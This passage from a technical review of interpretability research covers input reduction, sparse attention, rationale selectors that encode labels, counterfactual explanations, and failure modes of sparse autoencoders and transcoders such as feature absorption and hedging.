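Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a map that changes when the weights are randomised depends on the model but may still misrepresent it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image classifier and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the test can show. Researchers have since adapted the idea to SAEs by training them on transformers with random weights.

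### Deleting the rest of the input

A stricter test removes everything outside the short list and checks whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, the features on the list are sufficient for that answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they called input reduction, repeatedly deleting the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same.

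One of the models tested answered questions about a paragraph. It correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to "did", and the model's confidence rose to 0.91. Reduction left an average of 2.3 words for these questions, 2.3 for questions about images, and 1.5 for a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

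Crowd workers then tried the same tasks on 200 examples each. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 with the full question to 32 with the reduced one, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When workers chose between a reduced input and one with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

It is less clear what "did" reveals about the original prediction. The model still had the whole paragraph, so it may have needed little from the question. In that case, the reduced question accurately represents a model that hardly uses questions. Alternatively, a one-word question may be so unlike the training data that the model's response to it has no bearing on how it handled the full one. Feng and colleagues favour a version of the second reading, in which models are overconfident on nonsense because they were not trained to be uncertain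 about it. When they trained the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the average length of reduced questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 words to 5.0.

The importance scores were also unstable from step to step. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after one minor word was deleted.

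Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did the same with pixels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels most important to a classifier. A standard network classified 92.5% of the full images correctly, and the same share of the reduced ones. Four people averaged 19.2% on 100 of the reduced images. Guessing gives 10%, and people score about 94% on full images. The gap is very large, though only four people were tested.

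On ImageNet's larger photographs, a network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often at the borders. In an image of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table.

These subsets were also specific to one network. A second network with the same design and training data but a different random start classified only 26% of the first network's reduced images correctly.

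Sufficient subsets were smaller for images that the networks misclassified, and averaging several networks made the subsets larger and raised accuracy. Sparser explanations therefore tended to accompany worse decisions, which is a problem for treating sparsity as a sign of quality. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should output nonsensical pixels if the model relies on them, and that methods biased towards sensible-looking explanations may mislead.

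### Sparse attention

Instead of extracting a short list afterwards, researchers can build sparsity into the model. Many language models use attention, which combines information from different words by taking a weighted average:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's internal vector at word $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Softmax, the usual function for computing the weights, never gives exactly zero. For raw scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, it gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. An alternative called sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The words with nonzero weights are not necessarily the words that mattered.

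Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested that reading on two sentiment datasets and one news-topic dataset, using recurrent networks and transformers. Their concern was that by the time the model computes the average, each vector $h_i$ contains information from many words, not only word $i$.

They used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced each vector, and summarised the spread as an entropy between 0 (one word has all the influence) and 1 (all words have equal influence). With sparsemax, the average entropy ranged from 0.46 to 0.91. For the transformer on film reviews, it was 0.72 with sparsemax and 0.76 with softmax. In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.72 is equivalent to about 45 words sharing the influence equally. Sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of six comparisons, but four of those drops were smaller than the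 standard deviation.

They also compared the attention weights with each word's importance to the final output. On the film reviews, the correlation fell as they made attention sparser, possibly because a model with fewer vectors to draw on stores information about more words in each.

The comparison depends on the importance scores, which are themselves attributions and may be wrong. Meister and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made explanations more useful on their own measure. To avoid relying on uncertain scores, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew which inputs a model had to use. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales (short selections of input words).

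More recent work applies sparsity throughout a language model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add an on-off gate to each attention edge, the link through which one token receives information from another. They then fine-tune the model to keep as few gates open as possible while its prediction loss stays below a set target. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its edges with a loss target of 3.50, compared with the original model's loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25.

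Draye and colleagues needed fewer components to explain the behavior of the sparse models than that of the originals. In one task, they gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by most of the same string again, so the model had to copy the next letter. Explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges.

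This partly answers Meister and colleagues. A recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention is applied, and sparse attention cannot separate it. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, so removing most edges in every layer should limit the mixing. But in their main experiments, Draye and colleagues count heads and edges, not influential words. Their results also describe the fine-tuned model, which may compute the same outputs as the original in a different way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits the approach with making attention patterns interpretable, which is a more modest claim than identifying the inputs behind a decision.

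### Selectors that pass on the answer

Rationale models remove the mixing problem by hiding most of the input. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the original 2016 design, in which a selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale and a predictor classifies the text from the selected words alone. Training rewards the pair for correct labels and usually penalises long selections. Words outside the rationale cannot affect the predictor, so many researchers have called these explanations faithful by design.

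The weakness is that the selector reads the whole input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative, and the rationale is the single word "disappointed", which makes the mistake look understandable.

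In the story, the actual cause is "Iran", which the selector has learned to associate with negative reviews. Its developers trained it to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it passes on "disappointed" instead. That word would normally be weak evidence, since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes it on only when "Iran" or something similar has already led it to a negative label, the predictor learns that "disappointed" reliably indicates that label.

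The rationale passes the usual checks. The predictor received only the rationale, so deleting the rest of the review before the predictor runs would not change its output. The error appears only if someone edits the full review. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the label to positive, although the word "disappointed" is still there.

The selected word need not suggest the label. A selector could highlight a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one, or choose words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. The predictor would then get the label from the selection, not from what the words mean. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to recover a model's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. For the 2016 design, it succeeded 69% of the time on film reviews (chance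 is 50%) and 41% on news articles (chance is 25%). For a model whose selector and predictor were trained separately, the figures were 54% and 35%. As they point out, the positions contain information about the decision, but this does not prove that the predictor uses it.

In an extreme case of this problem, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector to pick one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit from that pixel alone with 96% accuracy. A pixel's value contains too little information for this, but its position can reveal the digit. With ten digits and hundreds of pixels, the selector can recognise the digit itself and reserve a different pixel for each.

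They also proved that a sparsity penalty favours this outcome. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with each selected feature, then the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input, because the choice of feature is enough to encode the label. Selecting the real evidence for a label usually takes more features, which increases the penalty. Sparsity works against faithfulness here because of the training objective, not because the model is badly trained.

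A second result is that sparse attributions can omit features that determine which other features matter. If a blood test for heart injury is normal, for example, a chest X-ray might be the best guide to a patient's risk, while an abnormal test might make a heart scan more relevant. The selector can use the blood test to choose the more relevant image and pass on only that image. The sparsity penalty favors leaving out the blood test, even though the test affects every decision.

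The same possibility complicates the results on reduced images. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets, and these networks classified other such subsets almost as well as full images. Carter and colleagues took this as evidence of real patterns in the data. But the original network's predicted class had guided the choice of pixels, so the pixels' positions may have partly revealed that class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns about retraining tests in general for this reason.

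Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X, which scores selections with a separate predictor trained on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. This predictor cannot learn a selector's code during training, so it should fail on the single pixels. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) got past the check by deliberately encoding a model's predictions in highlighted words that tend to occur with the predicted label. With ten words per film review, the EVAL-X predictor reached 83.7% accuracy and the check did not flag the explanations. A check of this kind can detect an arbitrary code, but it gives no grounds for rejecting a word like "disappointed", which does suggest the label.

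Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formally define encoding in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label even after we know those inputs' values. The researchers found encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for a task they tested.

The problem persists in newer rationale models. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its selector passed a signal to the classifier in most cases, usually through the position of the chosen text. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which building the selector and predictor from pretrained language models led to poor rationales. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a model correctly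 labelling a beer review positive with only a full stop as its rationale, though they say they picked the example for effect.

Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random-looking 10% of each review, chosen by a selector that was not optimised to help the predictor. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it had probably memorised much of its training data. As a remedy, they train an adversary to find meaningless selections that can sway the predictor, and train the predictor to treat these as noise.

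### What would change the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to reverse the order. The model first classifies the full text, and a selector then looks for a few words from which the same model gives the same answer. The selection can no longer cause the decision, and the selected words are guaranteed to support it. But the word "did" would pass this test too. Words that are sufficient by themselves may have played little part when the model read the whole text.

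Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, ask instead which features would have to change for the decision to change. Their measure, the sparse explanation value (SEV), compares a person with a reference, such as the typical values among people who received the opposite decision. In its counterfactual form, it is

$$\mathrm{SEV}^- = \min |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_{S}) \neq f(x)$$

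where $S$ is a set of features and $x_S$ is the person's data with those features set to their reference values. The other form, SEV⁺, starts from the reference and counts how many of the person's own values are enough to produce the person's decision.

A model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference, which the model rates as low risk, has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a bachelor's degree. Changing any one of the applicant's features to the reference value leaves the rating high, but changing both housing and loan amount makes it low, so SEV⁻ is 2. Starting from the reference, changing only the loan amount to the applicant's value makes the rating high, so SEV⁺ is 1.

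These statements are true of the model by construction, because each one reports what the model outputs on a specific input. They don't depend on an imitation model, which could be wrong, or on a selector, which could pass on a code. They also don't require a sparse model. On a German credit dataset, a logistic regression that used all 20 features had an average SEV⁻ of 1.74. On a dataset about income, a model with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. A model that Sun and colleagues trained for a low SEV⁺ on the same dataset had an average of 1, with no coefficients at zero. The number of parts in a model can therefore be a poor guide to how briefly its decisions can be explained.

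Rankings from other attribution methods did worse at this task. For a seven-feature model of reoffending risk, Sun and colleagues changed features in the order of importance given by LIME or SHAP. On average, they had to change about half of the features to reverse a decision. Features with high scores are not always the ones that would change the outcome.

The guarantee covers only what SEV measures. The loan applicant could also get a low-risk rating by changing the loan amount and the education level, so there are two equally short explanations, and each leaves out a third feature that also matters. A different reference could give a different explanation. Some changes may be impossible to make together because one feature affects another. Knowing which changes would reverse a decision also does not show how the model computed it.

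Developers can also exclude features that an applicant cannot change, such as sex and age, from the explanation. When Sun and colleagues did this for a linear model of reoffending risk, 34% of the decisions had no explanation, because no change to the remaining features reversed them. Retraining the model reduced this to 3% and cut the average explanation from 3.2 features to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. They acknowledge that excluding features from explanations may hide a model's biases. For example, an explanation that omits age can be short and correct even if the model relies on age.

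## Sparse dictionaries tested where the true features are known

Nobody knows which features a language model represents, so researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with them directly. Instead, they generate artificial activations from features they choose, train an SAE on those activations, and check whether its latents match the chosen features. These experiments test the best theoretical argument for sparsity, that it can pick out the true features from the many alternatives that fit the activations equally well.

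### Why sparsity can find the right features

Zhao's example of two rotated latents showed that reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), this is especially a problem when the dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions. Whether a sparsity penalty solves it depends on how often the features occur.

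Suppose there are two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. One dictionary uses these directions. Another rotates both by 45 degrees and allows negative strengths. Both reconstruct every activation exactly. When only one feature is present, the correct dictionary uses one latent and the rotated one uses two. When both are present, the activation is (1, 1), which lies along one of the rotated directions, so the correct dictionary uses two latents and the rotated one uses one.

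If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is present on 18% of inputs and both are present on 1%. The correct dictionary then uses an average of 0.20 latents per input and the rotated one uses 0.37, so a sparsity penalty selects the correct one. But if each feature is present on 90% of inputs, the correct dictionary uses an average of 1.80 latents and the rotated one uses 1.17, so the same penalty selects the rotated one.

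The argument therefore assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. It also assumes that only a few features are present at once, that they occur in combinations varied enough to tell them apart, and that their directions don't overlap too much. One exact form of this last condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different descriptions that each use $m$ latents or fewer, because subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ directions that equals zero, making those directions linearly dependent. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, any three of the five directions are dependent but no two are, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only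 inputs with a single feature.

Theorems about recovering the dictionary itself rest on similar assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable even when their number is unknown, but it assumes, among other things, a limit on how many any input can contain. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique best solution for an SAE of the right size in the limit where inputs almost never contain more than one feature. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn from language models satisfy such conditions. The paper also argues that an SAE's encoder is too simple to find the best sparse description reliably, even with the correct dictionary.

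SAEs can recover the true features when the assumptions hold. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated activations from four features with perpendicular directions. The features occurred independently, one on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why independence helps by deriving conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. Features meet these conditions easily if switching one off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. A feature that appears only when another is present does not meet them, and many ordinary concepts are like this, such as "golden retriever", which applies only when "dog" does.

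### Absorption

Suppose a model has a general feature for "starts with S" and a specific feature for "short", which never occurs without it. The general feature occurs alone on 15% of inputs and together with the specific one on 5%. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. A merged dictionary keeps the general latent's direction but changes the specific latent's direction to the sum of both features, so that one latent is enough to represent "short".

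| Features present | Share of inputs | Latents active, correct dictionary | Latents active, merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| General and specific | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Average per input | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the merged one is sparser. Its general latent is inactive on a quarter of the inputs that contain the general feature.

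Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and proved that a sparsity penalty favours it. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of the general and specific features, perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the general latent fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent at strength 1. The specific latent's direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so the reconstruction is

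$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is correct for every value of $\delta$. The average L1 of the two latents' strengths is

$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}$$

where $p_{10}$ is the probability that the general feature occurs alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both occur. With the probabilities in the table, it falls from 0.25 to 0.20 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

This proof lets the merged direction grow longer than the others. If every direction has length one, as in most SAEs, the merged latent has to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, and the average L1 falls only to about 0.22, but absorption is still favored. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for directions of length one under both L1 and TopK. TopK has no penalty to reduce, but merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can improve the reconstruction.

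The toy SAE behaved as the proof predicts. When Chanin and colleagues made one of the rare features appear only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. Absorption was partial when the common feature varied in strength. The common feature's latent then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and did not fire when the common feature was at 0.75.

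When the strengths are constant, researchers cannot tell from the activations that the merged dictionary is wrong. A general feature with a special case produces the same activations as two features that never occur together, one of which points along $f_1 + f_2$. People prefer the first description because "starts with S" is a simpler concept than "starts with S, except for 'short'". Researchers have to look at what the model does with the activations to find out whether it uses that concept.

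Chanin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model that can usually name a word's first letter. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

In one SAE with an L0 of 59, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. The S latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed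 a similar amount of "starts with S".

Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. The model's answer therefore depended on first-letter information stored in a latent that most readers would label "short".

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 and in those with more latents. Their test counted a case only when the letter's main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer, so it probably undercounts absorption.

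Absorption is easy to miss because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading passages on which it fires. Every passage for the S latent may contain a word that starts with S, so the label will look right. The errors are in the passages where the latent should fire but doesn't. Latents from sparser SAEs (those with a low L0) generally had high precision and low recall, so they looked cleaner but missed more cases.

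### Dictionaries with too few latents

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a different error that occurs when there are too few. A latent for one feature also takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Hedging comes from minimizing reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty.

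Suppose an SAE has a single latent, the general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, and both features occur on 10%. Pointing the latent exactly at the general feature leaves an average squared error of 0.10, all of it from the missing specific feature. Adding 0.3 of the specific feature's direction for each unit of the general one reduces the error to about 0.07. The latent then wrongly adds some of the specific feature to three quarters of the inputs on which it fires, but this adds less error than the change removes on the remaining quarter.

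A stronger L1 penalty does not fix this case. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, a strong enough penalty did restore the correct latent when the two features were only positively correlated and each could occur alone, so sparsity can reduce some kinds of hedging.

The researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then training it further alongside a copy without the new latents. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift was larger than chance for every dictionary size tested from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger for the small dictionaries.

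Making the dictionary smaller therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, and making it larger does the opposite. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. They reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small.

### An L0 that is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE can also hedge when it has enough latents but too few of them can be active at once. The experiments mainly used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and the average doesn't have to be a whole number.

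Their first toy model had five features with perpendicular directions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the others, which were not correlated with one another. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five features. They started a second SAE, with L0 set to 1.8, at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction.

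When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, those latents included a negative component of the first feature instead. They consider this especially harmful because most topics in language rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative Harry Potter component, which would make no sense to anyone trying to interpret it.

The second toy model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected. With L0 set to 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, though many latents were still correct.

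The researchers then built the correct dictionary by hand and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary at the same L0. A typical input contains 11 features, so the correct dictionary must leave out about six of them and loses their contribution. The mixed latents recover some of this loss by using the correlations to predict which other features are present.

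Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality at each L0, and they judge the design with better reconstruction at the same L0 to be better. In the toy model, the trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, they explained more than twice as much of the variation in the activations, although their latents hardly resembled the true features. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than these SAEs on this part of the plot.

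The ranking is misleading only below the true L0. At the true L0 of 11, the trained dictionary and the correct one are the same. But researchers don't know the true L0 of a language model's activations, so they can't tell whether a comparison was made below it.

Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but when they lowered it from 20 to 11, the dictionary learned the correct features.

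### Estimating the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate the right L0 without knowing the true features. For an input $x$ and a latent with direction $d_j$, they compute the projection

$$z_j = d_j \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$$

which measures how much of the latent's direction the activation contains, whether or not the latent fires. They do this for every latent and every input in a batch of $b$ inputs, sort all the results from largest to smallest, and take the value at position $n \times b$. This is roughly the $n$th largest projection on a typical input.

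They choose an $n$ well above any plausible L0, so that the value comes from latents that should be inactive. A latent that represents a single absent feature should have a projection close to zero, while a latent that mixes features overlaps with some that are present and has a larger projection. The best L0 should therefore give the lowest value, though finding it requires training a separate SAE at each candidate L0.

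In the toy model with 50 features, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both choices of $n$ shown, 12 and 18. The average similarity between pairs of latents was also lowest at that L0.

The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As a separate check, they used more than 100 classification tasks to test how well a few latents could detect a given concept. For Llama, the projection value had a clear minimum near an L0 of 200, where the latents also did best on the classification tasks. For layer 5 of Gemma, the projection value rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and classification performance peaked at this bend in the curve. For layer 12, the BatchTopK SAEs had their minimum between 200 and 250.

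Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. If they are right, the two purposes of sparsity conflict, because an account with 200 active latents per token would be closer to the features the model represents than one with 50, but takes longer to read.

The evidence that a very low L0 damages latents is fairly strong, since it comes from the toy models, the projections and the classification tasks. The estimate of about 200 is less certain. For layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest value was somewhere in a long, nearly flat stretch at a higher L0 than the bend, so the researchers used the bend instead. They also found that the method worked best on language models with $n$ at about half the number of latents, and they tested only three layers of two small models.

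*A is for Absorption* reported a much lower best L0 for the same Gemma model. The first-letter latents had the highest average F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. These results suggest that no single L0 suits every latent, but they don't refute the estimate of 200, because the experiments used other SAEs and a narrower task.

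Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this too. At an L0 of 750, many of Gemma's latents had projections closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, while another group had much larger projections. They suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on the classification tasks at high L0, and this fits their explanation.

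### What toy models assume

The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* are much simpler than a language model. They have fewer features than dimensions, and the feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The SAE also has exactly one latent per feature. Language models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents, which would cause some hedging at any L0.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more demanding test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, an average of 34 of which are present on each input. The features include hierarchies and correlations. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with the correct answers. A higher L0 improved recall but reduced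 precision.

The design with the best reconstruction, which selects latents one at a time, recovered features poorly. When the researchers increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved but its latents got worse. In another synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations.

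Some of the shortfall in *SynthSAEBench* follows from giving the SAEs a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They also acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate, and that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include.

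All of these tests assume that every feature is a fixed direction, as the argument for sparsity requires. This makes failures more informative than successes. An SAE that fails when this assumption is true is unlikely to do better when it is false, provided that the correlations and hierarchies that caused the failure also exist in language models. The first-letter experiments confirm this for absorption.

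### Features of the data or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have questioned whether activations contain enough information to identify a model's features. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which its computations use. Text and images contain many patterns that a model never learns to use, and some remain visible in its activations. For example, a model might receive two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but treat them as independent. A dictionary could describe the curve in detail, even though the curve plays no role in the model's computation.

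In another of their examples, a model sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's features are then blue, red, square and circle, and every object has two of them. An SAE with four latents can instead use one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. Both dictionaries have the same number of latents and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Each combination latent would be easy to name, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model treats a blue square as a single concept.

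Changing the strength of the penalty probably would not help, because the combinations are sparser at any strength. Collecting more activations would not help either. Colour and shape are the right features because of how later layers use them, and the activations do not contain this information.

The argument shows that this kind of error is possible but doesn't establish how common it is in language models. The experiment with "short" is partly reassuring, because the SAE's latents did contain a direction that affected the model's answer, though not where a reader would look for it. Dorrell reports that SAEs meet the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training dataset but increasingly fail to meet them on more distant datasets. This gives some support to Apollo's concern and suggests that a dictionary depends on the choice of data as well as on the model.

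Apollo's researchers recommend using information about the computation when choosing the dictionary, such as the model's weights or the activations of several layers. One existing method that does this is the transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers doubt that any public method in its basic form handles all their counterexamples.

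## Sparse replacement layers that compute by a different route

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer, which an SAE cannot do. Researchers can then read a computation from the connections between latents. But the transcoder may compute the right output by a different method from the layer's, and a sparsity penalty can favour such a method.

### Why researchers replaced the layers

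Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAEs make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP. An SAE latent usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of a latent before the MLP on a latent after it varies with the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one passage, without learning whether it would do so elsewhere or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

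A transcoder has an encoder, latents and a decoder, as an SAE does, but its training loss compares its output with the MLP's output:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of the latents. The direct effect of latent $i$ in one layer on latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the first latent writes and $e_j$ is the direction that the second one reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product in brackets is a fixed number that describes the connection on all inputs. This did not make the latents harder to read. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which were which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the first and 38 of the second.

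Researchers at Anthropic took the idea further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output adds up contributions from every layer so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

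where $a^k$ lists the strengths of the latents that read from layer $k$. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-duplicates. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Cross-layer latents also got higher automated interpretability scores. When the largest cross-layer transcoder for a small 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

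Ameisen and colleagues describe the risk in the same example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is wrong on this point if the model works this way. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could use different mechanisms from the model.

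Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that he and others underestimated how much the move from SAEs to transcoders changed. A monosemantic dictionary that accounts for a model's activations validly describes what they contain, even if it is awkward for studying the computation. A transcoder with the wrong mechanism can be just as readable and accurate on its training data, yet give a false account of how the model works. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. He also notes that a transcoder can depart only so far from the model's computation, because it replaces a single step and is trained to match the model's own output at that step. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

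### One latent for a repeated input

A single step can still leave room for a different mechanism. Olah shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

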